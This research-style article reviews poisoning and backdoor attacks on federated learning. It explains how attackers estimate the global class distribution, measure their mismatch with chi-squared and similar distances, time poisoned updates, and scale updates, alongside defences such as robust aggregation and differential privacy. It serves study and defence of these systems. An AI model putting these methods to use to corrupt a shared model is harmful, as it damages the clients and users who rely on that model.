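# Estimating the global data distribution to poison federated learning, and hiding it as a defence

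## Federated learning, poisoned updates and the global data distribution

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with many separate clients, such as phones, hospitals or banks. Each client trains the model on its own data and sends only the resulting change in the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) to a central server, which combines the changes. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), working at Google, named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They had phones in mind, because the photographs and typed messages on them make good training material but are often too private or too bulky to collect in one place. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) lists Google's mobile keyboard and Apple's "Hey Siri" voice classifier among the products that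 used the method, along with proposals in medicine, finance and manufacturing.

In federated learning, whoever runs the server has no access to the training data and so cannot easily check that an update came from honest training. A client under an attacker's control can send a poisoned update, one made to damage the shared model or plant a hidden behaviour in it. *Curse or Redemption?* (Zawad, Ali and colleagues, 2021) found that planted behaviours took hold more often when the mix of classes in the attacker's data was close to the global data distribution, the mix across all the clients' data combined. An attacker therefore has a reason to estimate this distribution, which may give a defender a reason to hide it.

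### One round of federated averaging

The standard training algorithm, federated averaging, proceeds in rounds. At the start of round $t$ the server picks a random set $S_t$ of clients and sends them the current global model, with weights $w^t$. Each selected client $k$ then trains on its own $n_k$ examples. It splits them into small batches, computes for each batch the gradient (the direction in which the model's error grows fastest) and moves the weights a short step the opposite way. After one or more passes over its data the client holds new weights $w_k^t$ and sends the server its update, $\Delta_k^t = w_k^t - w^t$. The server adds to the old model an average of the updates, weighted by the number of examples behind each:

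$$w^{t+1} = w^t + \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{n}\,\Delta_k^t, \qquad n = \sum_{k \in S_t} n_k.$$

The total $n$ counts only the clients selected in that round, as Liu, Hu and Shu (2022) state explicitly in *Assisting Backdoor Federated Learning with Whole Population Knowledge Alignment*. Letting clients take many local steps between averages greatly reduces communication. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, McMahan and colleagues reached 85% accuracy in 2,000 rounds. Ordinary training took 99,000 steps, each of which would have needed its own round in the federated setting.

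Suppose now that three clients train a model to tell cats, dogs and birds apart.

| Client | Examples | Cats | Dogs | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 540 (90%) | 60 (10%) | 0 (0%) |
| B | 300 | 60 (20%) | 210 (70%) | 30 (10%) |
| C | 100 | 0 (0%) | 10 (10%) | 90 (90%) |
| All three | 1,000 | 600 (60%) | 280 (28%) | 120 (12%) |

The bottom row gives the global class proportions. Writing $p_k(c)$ for the share of class $c$ at client $k$, and summing over all the clients,

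$$p(c) = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, p_k(c),$$

so that for cats $0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.2 + 0.1 \times 0 = 0.6$. A plain average of the three percentages would give 37% cats, 30% dogs and 33% birds, which is badly wrong, because client C holds few examples. If the server happened to select only B and C for a round, the data behind that round would be 15% cats, 55% dogs and 30% birds. A single round can thus give a distorted picture of the whole federation.

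The weights $n_k/n$ are the same in both formulas, so if each client takes just one step using all its data, the weighted average of the clients' gradients exactly equals the gradient on their pooled data. With more local steps, the equality becomes approximate. In both cases, the class proportions help determine how the global model changes, and the inference methods described later exploit this.

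### Heterogeneity and how researchers simulate it

Clients A, B and C differ sharply from one another. The literature calls such data "non-IID", short for not independent and identically distributed, and heterogeneity is the degree of the difference. Avent and colleagues describe its forms using each client's distribution $P_k(x, y)$ over inputs $x$ and labels $y$. This is the product of $P_k(y)$, how often each label occurs, and $P_k(x \mid y)$, what the inputs with that label look like. Label shares can vary between clients while the inputs within a label stay alike. For example, kangaroos appear almost only in Australia and in zoos. Clients can also have the same label shares but different inputs, as when some photograph parked cars under snow and others don't. People may also disagree about the right label for the same input, and some clients hold far more data than others.

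Class proportions are only one part of the global data distribution. An attacker who learned that the federation above held 60% cats would still not know whether they were tabbies on sofas or strays at night. Most experiments in this field vary mainly the class proportions. This is convenient because researchers can divide an existing labelled collection unevenly, but Avent and colleagues listed how clients' data differ in practice as an open question.

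One of the two usual ways to divide the data among clients is to limit the number of classes each client holds. McMahan and colleagues sorted 60,000 images of handwritten digits by label, cut them into 200 blocks of 300, and gave each of 100 clients two blocks, so most clients held only two digits. With one choice of training settings, the model took 229 rounds to reach 99% accuracy, compared with 20 on shuffled data. Heterogeneity does not always slow training. On Shakespeare's plays, with each speaking role as a client, training took 41 rounds with the natural split and 192 with a balanced, shuffled one, perhaps because a few roles have so many lines. Zawad and colleagues turned the class limit into a scale from 0 to 1, the Heterogeneity Index. If each client may hold at most $c$ of $C$ classes, the index is $1 - (c-1)/(C-1)$, so a limit of two classes out of ten gives 0.89.

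The other way draws each client's class proportions at random from a Dirichlet distribution, whose samples are lists of shares that add up to one. Hsu, Qi and Brown (2019), in *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification*, drew client $k$'s proportions as $q_k \sim \mathrm{Dir}(\alpha p)$, where $p$ is the class mix around which the clients vary and $\alpha$ sets how tightly they cluster. Every client's mix approaches $p$ as $\alpha$ grows without limit, and each client ends up with a single class as $\alpha$ falls towards zero. They split CIFAR-10 among 100 clients, and with five clients per round the accuracy of plain federated averaging fell to around 35% when the data were highly skewed. Adding momentum from earlier rounds to the server's update kept it above 75%.

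Values of $\alpha$ from different papers are not always comparable. *Rethinking LoRA for Data Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2026) describes Dirichlet sampling as common practice and uses $\alpha = 0.5$ for severe heterogeneity. It gives every class the full parameter $\alpha$, whereas Hsu, Qi and Brown divide $\alpha$ among the classes, so with ten classes, 0.5 in the first convention equals 5 in the second. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and an average of 10% per class, the proportion of a client's data in a given class has a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points in the first convention and about 24 in the second.

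### Two aims of poisoning

Some attackers want to make the global model worse at everything. Avent and colleagues call these attacks untargeted and measure them by the fall in the model's accuracy. A backdoor attack is subtler, because the model should behave normally except on inputs that carry a chosen trigger, such as a small mark in the corner of a photograph. The attacker wants the model to give those inputs a particular label. In Avent and colleagues' example, a model labels cars and birds correctly, but labels a green car "bird" when someone adds the mark to the picture. The two aims overlap in some attacks, such as one that spoils accuracy for all but a few clients, but most studies focus on one or the other.

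Accuracy on ordinary inputs will not reveal a backdoor, because the attacker takes care to preserve that accuracy. Researchers therefore also report the attack success rate, which is the share of test inputs with the trigger that the model assigns to the target label, excluding inputs that already belong to the target class. Suppose the target is "bird" and an evaluator adds the trigger to 1,000 test images, 100 of which show birds. If the model labels 720 of the other 900 as birds, the attack success rate is 80%. Zawad and colleagues state this exclusion explicitly. Without it, a model with no backdoor would score 10% if it classified every image correctly.

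The attacker can pursue either aim through the data or through the update. In data poisoning, the compromised client trains as usual but on altered examples, such as images with a trigger and a false label. In update poisoning (also called "model poisoning"), it directly changes the weights it sends. Update poisoning can do whatever data poisoning can, because poisoned data does harm only through the update. It also allows more, such as scaling the update. Client C in the example supplies a tenth of the data, so the server multiplies its update by 0.1. An attacker at C could multiply the update by ten beforehand to cancel this. Liu and colleagues point out that this replaces the global model completely only when the honest updates sum to almost nothing, as they do near the end of training. Earlier in training, the honest updates dilute the planted behaviour and later rounds overwrite it.

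### Robust aggregation, secure aggregation and differential privacy

Robust aggregation replaces the weighted average with a rule that limits the influence of outliers. If five clients propose changes of 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 9.2 to some weight, the average is 2 and the median is 0.2, so a server that takes the median for each weight largely ignores the last client. A trimmed mean discards a fixed share of the highest and lowest values before averaging. Norm clipping shrinks any update whose length exceeds a limit, which weakens the tenfold scaling just described. Krum keeps a single update, the one closest to most of the others. These rules work best when honest updates resemble one another, and Sagar, Li and colleagues (2023) note in *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* that most of the rules assume this. Heterogeneity undermines the assumption, because an honest client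 C, with its 90% birds, may look more suspicious than a careful attacker. Sameera K. M., Nicolazzo and colleagues (2025) still gave this difficulty as the reason for designing a new defence in *GShield*.

Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that protects clients from the server by giving it the sum of their updates without revealing the individual updates. In one family of protocols, the clients add random masks to their updates, and the protocol removes the masks from the total. The security goal in *FastSecAgg* (2020) is that the server should learn nothing about the other clients' updates beyond what it can infer from the sum. *Aggregation Service for Federated Learning* (2022) observes that, in any protocol that computes a sum, a server that colludes with all the clients but one can subtract their updates and recover the remaining client's update. Secure aggregation also conflicts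 with robust aggregation, because rules such as Krum need to compare individual updates, and a server that receives only the sum cannot apply them in the ordinary way.

Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn about a single participant from the result. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two collections of data that differ only in the presence of one client's records. A randomised training procedure $\mathcal{A}$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $S$ of possible outputs,

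$$P(\mathcal{A}(D) \in S) \le e^{\varepsilon} P(\mathcal{A}(D') \in S) + \delta.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0$, one client's participation can make any outcome at most about 10.5% more likely. In practice the server clips each update and adds random noise to the combination. Clients that do not trust the server can add noise themselves before sending their updates, but this reduces accuracy more. Because noise can also weaken backdoors, with some loss of accuracy, Liu and colleagues list differential privacy among the defences against poisoning. But the guarantee covers each client's contribution, not facts about the whole population such as the class proportions.

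### What a malicious client and a curious server can observe

A malicious client receives the global model in every round it joins and can inspect all the weights. It also has its own data and full control over its training. Liu and colleagues also assume it can use public datasets, and can discard or duplicate examples to get whatever class proportions it wants. It does not receive the other clients' updates or data.

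The number of global models an attacker collects depends on the setting. In training across phones, Avent and colleagues report that the population is typically a million to ten billion devices, with 50 to 5,000 taking part in each round, so a given phone will probably take part only once. An attacker therefore needs many devices to follow the model from round to round. When 2 to 100 organisations train together, most of them take part in every round, and a single dishonest one can compare each global model with the previous one.

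The server has a wider view because, in ordinary federated averaging, it receives each client's update separately, together with the number of examples that determines the update's weight. The usual worry is an "honest-but-curious" server, whose operator follows the protocol but studies whatever the server receives. *VFEFL* (2025), for example, assumes a server that may try gradient inversion, which reconstructs training data from what a client sends, and assumes malicious clients as well. Secure aggregation lets the server see only the sum of the updates, which is enough to compute the next global model.

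Neither party receives the global class proportions, but a client may be able to estimate them from its own data. When the clients' data are alike, each client holds a random sample of the whole. With 500 examples, its estimate for a class that makes up 10% of the data will typically be off by little more than one percentage point. Zawad and colleagues write that in this case "the total distribution is a public secret". When the data are heterogeneous, a client's own examples are no longer a reliable guide. Client C, judging by its own photographs, would estimate that birds make up 90% of the federation's data, when the true figure is 12%.

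Even so, an attacker may be able to guess the global distribution when clients' data differ widely. Hsu, Qi and Brown drew their clients around a uniform mix of ten classes, so the global proportions stay near 10% each however much the clients differ. Even if each of 100 equal-sized clients held only one random class, a class's global share would typically differ from 10% by only about three percentage points. An attacker who ignored its own data and assumed equal shares would be nearly right. Standard benchmarks are often balanced in this way, and an experiment on one of them can make the global distribution look harder to guess than it is. In a real federation the shares may be very unequal, and the accuracy of an outsider's guess is then limited by what is publicly known about the clients.

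## Measuring how far the attacker's data differ from the global data

An attacker who wants a mix of classes close to the global one needs a number for "close". Zawad and colleagues used the chi-squared distance,

$$\chi^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{c} \frac{(O_i - E_i)^2}{E_i},$$

where $c$ is the number of classes, $E_i$ is the frequency of class $i$ in the combined training data and $O_i$ is its frequency in the attacker's data. (The letters stand for "expected" and "observed", as in statistics.) The distance is zero when the two mixes match exactly. Because of the division by $E_i$, a given gap counts for more in a rare class. Five percentage points too many is a small error for a class that makes up 40% of the data and a large one for a class that makes up 1%.

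"Frequency" here has to mean a proportion, not a count. Suppose the clients together hold 10,000 examples in four classes (4,000, 3,000, 2,000 and 1,000) and an attacker holds 100 (40, 30, 20 and 10). The class proportions are identical, but the raw counts give a distance of 9,801, all of it due to the difference in size. An attacker with these counts in reverse order (10, 20, 30 and 40) would have almost the same distance, 9,802.2. With proportions, the two distances are 0 and 1.21.

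The table works through that second attacker and a more careful one.

| Class | Global share | Reversed mix | Contribution | Close mix | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.225 | 0.35 | 0.006 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.033 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.050 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.900 | 0.15 | 0.025 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 1.208 | 1 | 0.031 |

In the reversed mix, the shares of classes 1 and 4 both differ from the global data by 30 percentage points, but class 4 contributes four times as much as class 1 because it is a quarter as common in the global data. Class 4 accounts for about three quarters of the total.

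The measure is not symmetric. If the close mix were the global one and the attacker held 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the distance would be $0.0025/0.35 + 0.0025/0.15 \approx 0.024$ instead of 0.031. The reversed mix gives 1.21 in both directions, but only because its proportions are the global ones in reverse order. Gibbs and Su (2002), in *On choosing and bounding probability metrics*, warn that authors differ on the order of the two distributions and that at least one also takes the square root, so values from different papers may not be directly comparable.

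### The maximum, and the trouble with rare classes

Expanding the square gives a more convenient form. Both sets of proportions add up to one, so

$$\chi^2 = \sum_i \frac{O_i^2}{E_i} - 2\sum_i O_i + \sum_i E_i = \sum_i \frac{O_i^2}{E_i} - 1.$$

If the $c$ classes are equally common, every $E_i$ is $1/c$ and the distance becomes $c\sum_i O_i^2 - 1$. No share exceeds one, so $O_i^2 \le O_i$ and the sum of squares is at most one. It equals one only when the attacker holds a single class. The maximum distance is therefore $c - 1$, which is 1 for two classes and 9 for ten. When the classes are not equally common, the maximum is $1/E_{\min} - 1$, where $E_{\min}$ is the share of the rarest class, and it is reached when the attacker holds only that class. In the four-class example the maximum is 9, whereas it would be 3 if the classes were equally common.

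The same value can thus describe very different attackers. Zawad and colleagues report results at distances from 0 to 0.9 for three tasks: sorting tweets into positive and negative, sorting CIFAR-10 images into ten classes, and recognising 62 kinds of handwritten characters. With two equally common classes, a distance of 0.9 means that about 97% of the attacker's data belong to one class, which is almost as lopsided as possible. With ten, it could mean 38% in one class and about 7% in each of the others. Dividing by the maximum does not solve the problem, because an attacker who holds half the classes in equal amounts scores 1 however many classes there are, which is the maximum for two classes but only a ninth of the maximum for ten.

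If a class is absent from the global data and the attacker has even one example of it, the formula divides by zero and the distance is infinite. A class that neither side holds drops out of the sum. Replacing the zero with a small number keeps the distance finite, but the result then depends largely on the number chosen. If 5% of the attacker's data belong to the absent class, that class contributes 2.4 to the sum when its global share is set to 0.1%, and about 25 when it is set to 0.01%.

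Rare classes cause a milder form of the same problem, and probably a more common one in practice. An attacker usually has only an estimate of the global shares. If 5% of the attacker's data is in a class whose true global share is 0.1%, that class contributes 2.4 to the measure. Estimating the share at 0.2% cuts the contribution to 1.15, even though the estimate is off by only a tenth of a percentage point. A class that the attacker lacks altogether contributes $E_i^2/E_i = E_i$, so missing a class that makes up 10% of the global data adds only 0.1. The measure therefore rises far more for a surplus of a rare class than for the complete absence of a common one, and the success of an attack may not follow the same pattern.

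### The distance is not the significance test

The formula is best known from Pearson's chi-squared test, which is used to judge whether a sample could plausibly have come from a given distribution. The test statistic is computed from counts, and for a sample of $n$ examples it equals $n$ times the distance above. It measures the strength of the evidence for a difference, so it grows with the sample even when the size of the difference, which the distance measures, stays the same. The close mix, for example, lies at a distance of 0.031. With 100 examples the statistic is 3.1, and random samples from the global mix would give a value at least that large about 37% of the time. With 1,000 examples it is 31, and random samples would give a value at least that large less than once in a million times.

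A distance between label distributions is easy to confuse with a test of whether they differ significantly. *Non-IID data in Federated Learning* (Jimenez G., Solans and colleagues, 2024), a survey of ways to measure heterogeneity, classifies the measure from Zawad and colleagues as such a test. But Zawad and colleagues used it as a distance, to relate the attacker's class mix to the success of the attack.

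The test does help interpret small distances. A random sample of $n$ examples from the global data lies at an average distance of $(c-1)/n$ from it, provided every class is present globally. For four classes and 100 examples that is 0.03, so the close mix is about as close as a random sample of that size. With 62 classes, the average distance for 100 examples would be 0.61. An attacker who can discard or duplicate examples can get closer to the global data than a random sample would, but a client at a distance of 0.6 in a task with many classes may just have little data.

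### Other ways to compare class proportions

Zawad and colleagues also tried the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, the Wasserstein distance and a measure they call "B-Distance". They found that any of them would work, and chose chi-squared because it is simple. The connection between distance and attack success therefore doesn't seem to depend on using chi-squared. But the measures capture different things, and they differ greatly in how far apart they place the same two examples.

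| Measure | Possible values | Reversed mix | Close mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared | 0 to infinity | 1.208 | 0.031 |
| Kullback-Leibler, natural logarithm | 0 to infinity | 0.456 | 0.014 |
| Jensen-Shannon, base-2 logarithm | 0 to 1 | 0.154 | 0.005 |
| Wasserstein, all classes one unit apart | 0 to 1 | 0.400 | 0.050 |
| Euclidean | 0 to $\sqrt{2}$ | 0.447 | 0.071 |

The reversed mix is 39 times as far from the global data as the close mix when measured by chi-squared, but only 8 times as far when measured by Wasserstein distance. If attack success fell linearly with one of these measures, it generally would not fall linearly with another.

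The Kullback-Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL} = \sum_i O_i \ln(O_i/E_i)$, is the average evidence that one of the attacker's examples gives, through its label, for the attacker's mix over the global one. Like chi-squared it is asymmetric, and infinite if the attacker holds a class that the global data lack. Because it takes the logarithm of the ratio, however, it reacts much less to rare classes. Gibbs and Su prove an upper bound by using the fact that the average of a logarithm never exceeds the logarithm of the average:

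$$\sum_i O_i \ln\frac{O_i}{E_i} \;\le\; \ln \sum_i O_i\,\frac{O_i}{E_i} \;=\; \ln(1 + \chi^2).$$

For the reversed mix, the bound is 0.79 and the divergence is 0.46. When the two mixes are nearly equal, the divergence is about half of $\ln(1+\chi^2)$. *On Relations Between the Relative entropy and $\chi^2$-Divergence, Generalizations and Applications* (2020) gives the exact limit. Because of the bound, a small chi-squared distance guarantees a small Kullback-Leibler divergence, but a small divergence can occur with a large chi-squared distance. For example, if there are two classes and the rarer makes up 0.01% of the global data and 1% of the attacker's, the divergence is only 0.036, while chi-squared is 0.98. Nearly all the attacker's data match the global data, so a large chi-squared distance caused by one tiny class is weak evidence of a poor match overall.

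The Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids both the asymmetry and the infinities by comparing each mix with the midpoint $M = (O+E)/2$ and averaging the results:

$$\mathrm{JS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i O_i \log_2\frac{O_i}{M_i} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i E_i \log_2\frac{E_i}{M_i}.$$

It reaches its maximum of 1 when the two sides have no class in common, and this fixed range makes thresholds easier to set. *Automating aggregation strategy selection in federated learning* (2026) describes a system in which clients report their class proportions and the server flags any client whose divergence from the global mix exceeds 0.1. That rule would flag the reversed mix but not the close one. *HERO* (2026), a benchmark for federated learning on successive tasks, instead averages the divergence over all pairs of clients, which measures heterogeneity without using a global mix. Jimenez G. and colleagues caution that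 both this divergence and Kullback-Leibler can be inaccurate when clients have few examples.

Wasserstein distance is the smallest total movement needed to turn one distribution into the other, with each proportion moved multiplied by the distance between its old and new classes. Those distances between classes have to be chosen first. They could reflect similarity, so that cats are closer to dogs than to lorries. If the four classes were in order and one unit apart, like star ratings, the Wasserstein distance would be 1.0 for the reversed mix and 0.15 for the close mix. If every pair of classes is one unit apart, the Wasserstein distance is half the sum of the absolute differences in proportions, as in the table.

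In federated learning, "earth mover's distance", normally another name for Wasserstein distance, often means the sum of the absolute differences in class proportions, without halving it. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Federated Learning with Non-IID Data*, use it this way, as does *Federated Visual Classification with Real-World Data Distribution* (2020). It runs from 0 to 2, and is 1.8 for a client with only one of ten equally common classes. Zhao and colleagues proved a bound on how far federated training drifts from training on pooled data, and the bound depends on this sum. In their experiments on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 81% when every client had the global mix of classes, 80% at a distance of 0.72 and 44% at 1.8. Five different mixes at the same distance gave almost the same accuracy, so they concluded that accuracy depended on the distance rather than the particular mix. But they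 rotated each mix through the ten clients, which made every class equally common overall, so the experiment could not show whether globally rare classes have a special effect.

The sum of absolute differences also doesn't depend on how a surplus is spread across classes. In an example from Gibbs and Su, the reference is ten equally common classes. One mix has 60% in one class and 10% in each of four others, and another has 20% in each of the same five. The sum is 1.0 for both mixes. The Kullback-Leibler divergence is 1.08 for the first and 0.69 for the second, and the chi-squared values are 3 and 1.

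Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared differences, is larger when the differences are concentrated in a few classes, but it ignores how rare those classes are. In the four-class example, moving five percentage points from class 1 to either class 2 or class 4 gives a Euclidean distance of 0.071, whereas chi-squared is 0.015 for the move to class 2 and 0.031 for the move to class 4, which is rarer. When all $c$ classes are equally common, chi-squared is $c$ times the squared Euclidean distance, so the two measures always rank attackers in the same order on balanced benchmarks.

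There is little agreement on which measure to use. *Whispers of Data* (2025), which infers clients' class proportions from their updates, scores its estimates with four: Wasserstein distance, Kullback-Leibler divergence, Jensen-Shannon divergence and the sum of absolute differences.

### Equal proportions, different inputs

All the calculations so far use only the labels. Suppose that in the earlier federation of cats, dogs and birds, 90% of the photographs of each animal were taken during the day and the rest at night. An attacker has the same proportion of each animal, but 90% of its photographs of each were taken at night. The chi-squared distance between the class proportions is zero, but it would be 7.1 if each combination of animal and lighting counted as a separate class. Merging categories never increases the chi-squared distance, so a distance based on labels gives a lower bound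 on the full difference but no upper bound.

*Federated Dataset Simulation* (Siomos, Ngo and colleagues, 2026) found a related mismatch between clients. It divided Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs, among 20 simulated clients, once by class and once by visual properties that a vision-language model had described. The split by visual properties gave clients more similar class proportions, with an average Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.32 compared with 0.57, but less similar images. The Fréchet Inception distance, which compares the averages and spreads of features that a pretrained network extracts from images, was 62 for the split by visual properties and 49 for the split by class. With five clients, the split by class had the larger Fréchet distance, so the mismatch is not universal, but the 20-client result shows that similar class proportions do not guarantee similar images.

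Several of the same measures also work on inputs. Wasserstein distance needs only a way to measure the distance between two examples, which is why it appears in a theoretical bound, described later, on how well an attack planned on substitute data carries over to the real federation. Chi-squared is harder to use on images, because almost no exact image occurs twice and the images must first be sorted into categories. This matters when interpreting Zawad and colleagues, who attribute the effect of the attacker's data to differences in "feature space", meaning how the model represents the inputs, but measure only the difference in class proportions.

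## How matching the global distribution changes a backdoor attack

Zawad and colleagues provide most of the evidence that attackers gain by matching the global class mix. They ran backdoor attacks on three simulated federations, one each for FEMNIST (handwritten characters), Sent140 (positive or negative tweets) and CIFAR-10.

| Task | Classes | Training examples | Clients | Clients per round | Rounds |
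|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 62 | 49,644 | 179 | 17 | 2,000 |
| Sent140 | 2 | 6,553 | 50 | 10 | 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 50,000 | 200 | 20 | 500 |

In the standard setup, half of the clients in each round were malicious, and each of these put the trigger on half of its training examples. If clients held similar amounts of data, about a quarter of each round's training examples carried the trigger. The attackers used the distributed backdoor attack, a 2019 method that splits one trigger into pieces and has each malicious client train on a single piece. They did not scale up their updates. In a side test, multiplying the weights by five or ten raised the attack's success only slightly and made the model less accurate.

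The researchers first varied how much the clients' data differed. At each level of heterogeneity, they ran the attack ten times with a different mix of classes in the attackers' data. As heterogeneity rose, median attack success fell and results varied more across the ten runs. The researchers attribute this to overfitting, where a client with few classes learns the features of those classes so strongly that they weaken the trigger's effect.

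The growing spread suggested that the attackers' own class mix mattered. To test this, Zawad and colleagues kept the honest clients' data fixed and compared 25 mixes for the attackers, averaging success over 20 rounds of attack. The setup lists only ten rounds in total for Sent140, so that task must have run differently. Success varied widely across the mixes.

More poisoned data did not reliably make the attack more successful. The researchers varied the number of attackers, the total number of poisoned examples and the attackers' class mix together, and found no clear link between success and the number of attackers or poisoned examples. Two other attack methods gave the same result on the image tasks. But in *SPA* (2025), which proposes a stealthier backdoor, success generally rose as the number of malicious clients increased from one to five. *SoK* (Lian, Zeng and Wang, 2026), a review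 of distributed backdoors with its own experiments, compared runs that differed only in the number of attackers. Adding attackers raised success every time, by 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points on average depending on the configuration.

Each added attacker in that study brought more poisoned updates, whereas Zawad and colleagues spread a fixed number of poisoned examples over more clients. This difference may explain part of the disagreement. Also, when half the clients in every round are already malicious, more poisoning may have little further effect.

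Zawad and colleagues found that attacks succeeded less often as the chi-squared distance between the attackers' data mix and the global one grew. Attackers with a small distance could outdo attackers who had more poisoned data but a worse match. The paper reports these results only as plots, with no slope, correlation coefficient or success rates for the 25 mixes, so the direction of the effect is clear but its strength is not. The only printed success rates by distance come from a test of a defence that feeds attackers a false distribution. In that test, success on FEMNIST fell from 91% at a distance of zero to 24% at 0.9.

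An attacker who knows nothing about the global distribution can instead make up for heterogeneity by placing poisoned examples late in training. Zawad and colleagues compared attackers who spread their poisoned examples evenly over ten training batches with attackers who put the same number into the first, middle or last five. Using the last five worked best, probably because less training on clean examples follows that could erase the trigger. Poisoning only the final batch worked about as well with 80% less poisoned data, and its advantage over even spreading grew with heterogeneity. These comparisons are also reported only as plots.

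### Distance or class coverage

Zawad and colleagues set the attackers' class mixes themselves, so their experiment shows that the mix affects the attack's success. It is less clear whether distance from the global mix is the reason, because an attacker far from the global mix usually has few or no examples of some classes, and that alone could affect success.

An attacker with no pictures of dogs never trains the model on a dog with the trigger, so the backdoor may work poorly on dogs. Each missing class would then lower the attack success rate roughly in proportion to its share of the test inputs. The test set usually has the same class mix as the training data, so an attacker whose data covers the test inputs well is also close to the global distribution. Success would therefore fall as the attacker's data gets further from the global distribution, even if matching the other clients' training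 data had no effect of its own.

The number of target-class examples an attacker has may matter separately. *SPA* identifies a shortage of them as the main difficulty that heterogeneity creates for an attacker. Too many could also be a problem, because training on triggered images that already belong to the target class does little to make the trigger override the features of other classes.

A fairly simple experiment could separate these explanations. Suppose ten classes are equally common, and two attackers each hold five of them in equal amounts. Both are at a chi-squared distance of 1, but only one holds the target class. If only distance matters, they should do equally well. The test would be even simpler on Sent140. If positive and negative tweets are equally common, an attacker with 90% positive tweets and one with 90% negative tweets are both at a distance of 0.64, but one has nine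 times as many examples of the target label. Zhao and colleagues compared the ordinary accuracy of five mixes at the same distance, but Zawad and colleagues report no such comparison for backdoors.

Other distance measures work as well as chi-squared, but this doesn't settle the question because the usual ones share its limitation. When all classes are equally common, swapping the labels of two classes in the attacker's data doesn't change chi-squared, the Kullback-Leibler divergence or the Jensen-Shannon divergence.

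### Clean training before the attack

Liu and colleagues use the global class mix before the attack begins. They consider an attacker who has only one chance to send a poisoned update and cannot choose when, because the server selects clients at random. A poisoned update sent early in training works poorly because the honest updates are still large enough to dilute the backdoor.

The attacker therefore has its compromised clients estimate the global class proportions from changes in the global model and build a clean training set with those proportions. They discard examples from classes they have too much of and add altered copies or images from elsewhere to the others. Until the attack, they train on this set and send unpoisoned updates. The better-matched data should help the global model converge sooner, so that honest updates are smaller by the time the poisoned one arrives.

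The argument for faster convergence rests on a bound. Take two copies of the current global model. Client $k$ trains one on its own data, and an imaginary central trainer trains the other on everyone's data. Let $g_c(w)$ be the average gradient over all the examples of class $c$ in the federation, at weights $w$, and $g_c^k(w)$ the average over client $k$'s examples of that class. With learning rate $\eta$, the two copies differ after one step by

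$$-\eta\left(\sum_c p_k(c)\,g_c^k(w) - \sum_c p(c)\,g_c(w)\right).$$

Adding and subtracting $\sum_c p_k(c)\,g_c(w)$ splits this into a part that depends on the class proportions and a part that depends on the examples within each class. The length of a sum is at most the sum of the lengths, so after $t$ steps

$$\|w_k^t - w_{\mathrm{cen}}^t\| \le \eta \sum_{\tau=0}^{t-1} \left( \Big\|\sum_c \big(p(c)-p_k(c)\big)\,g_c(w_{\mathrm{cen}}^\tau)\Big\| + \Big\|\sum_c p_k(c)\big(g_c^k(w_k^\tau)-g_c(w_{\mathrm{cen}}^\tau)\big)\Big\| \right).$$

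Client C from the earlier example has no cats, 10% dogs and 90% birds, while the global mix is 60% cats, 28% dogs and 12% birds. The differences $p(c)-p_k(c)$ are therefore 0.60, 0.18 and −0.78. If C could resample its data to match the global mix, these differences and the first term would be zero. The second term would remain, because C's ten dogs are a poor guide to the other 270 in the federation. C also can't make cat images by rotating or cropping its dog and bird images, so it would have to find them elsewhere. In their experiments, Liu and colleagues gave the attacker 1% of the whole dataset to draw on for this purpose.

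The proof bounds only how far one client's model can drift within one round. A lower bound on paper does not guarantee less drift in practice, and the proof does not cover backdoors. The claims that less drift speeds up convergence and that faster convergence weakens the dilution of the backdoor depend on experiments. Liu and colleagues plot the global model's accuracy, which rises faster with the preparation but ends at the same level. They do not report the size of the honest updates, which is supposed to connect faster convergence to a stronger backdoor.

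### The results on handwritten digits

Liu and colleagues tested the attack on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with 100 clients, ten of them taking part in each round. The attacker wanted the model to classify any digit with a small white square in the corner as "0". The global data were either balanced or imbalanced, and the clients' data differed either mildly ($\alpha = 1$) or strongly ($\alpha = 0.1$). They compared the attack with a baseline, which was the same attack without preparation, and with the distributed attack, which injected four pieces of the trigger in four successive rounds.

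The table shows the percentage success rate of attacks in round 11, averaged over the ten rounds after the injection and over ten randomly chosen attackers. The last three columns show the prepared attack, in which 5, 10 or 20% of all clients train on matched data beforehand.

| Global data, heterogeneity | Baseline | Distributed | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced, mild | 95.80 ± 1.84 | 23.25 ± 4.19 | 94.06 ± 5.97 | 94.50 ± 1.49 | 95.93 ± 2.46 |
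| Balanced, strong | 52.91 ± 4.66 | 77.78 ± 28.42 | 73.96 ± 22.98 | 76.58 ± 12.17 | 80.57 ± 27.21 |
| Imbalanced, mild | 15.46 ± 6.35 | 13.54 ± 3.24 | 44.82 ± 25.61 | 65.27 ± 28.11 | 66.14 ± 25.11 |
| Imbalanced, strong | 48.70 ± 41.45 | 52.34 ± 10.33 | 67.13 ± 18.19 | 75.14 ± 26.52 | 88.28 ± 10.11 |

With balanced data and mild heterogeneity, preparation brought no clear gain, but success was already 95.80% without it, which left little room for improvement. The largest gain came with imbalanced data and mild heterogeneity, where success rose from 15.46% to between 44.82% and 66.14%. The spreads are wide, but if they are standard deviations over the ten attackers, even the smallest gain in that row is about 3.5 standard errors, which is unlikely to be chance. In the row below, the gain from preparing 5% of clients is only about 1.3 standard errors, so chance could easily explain it.

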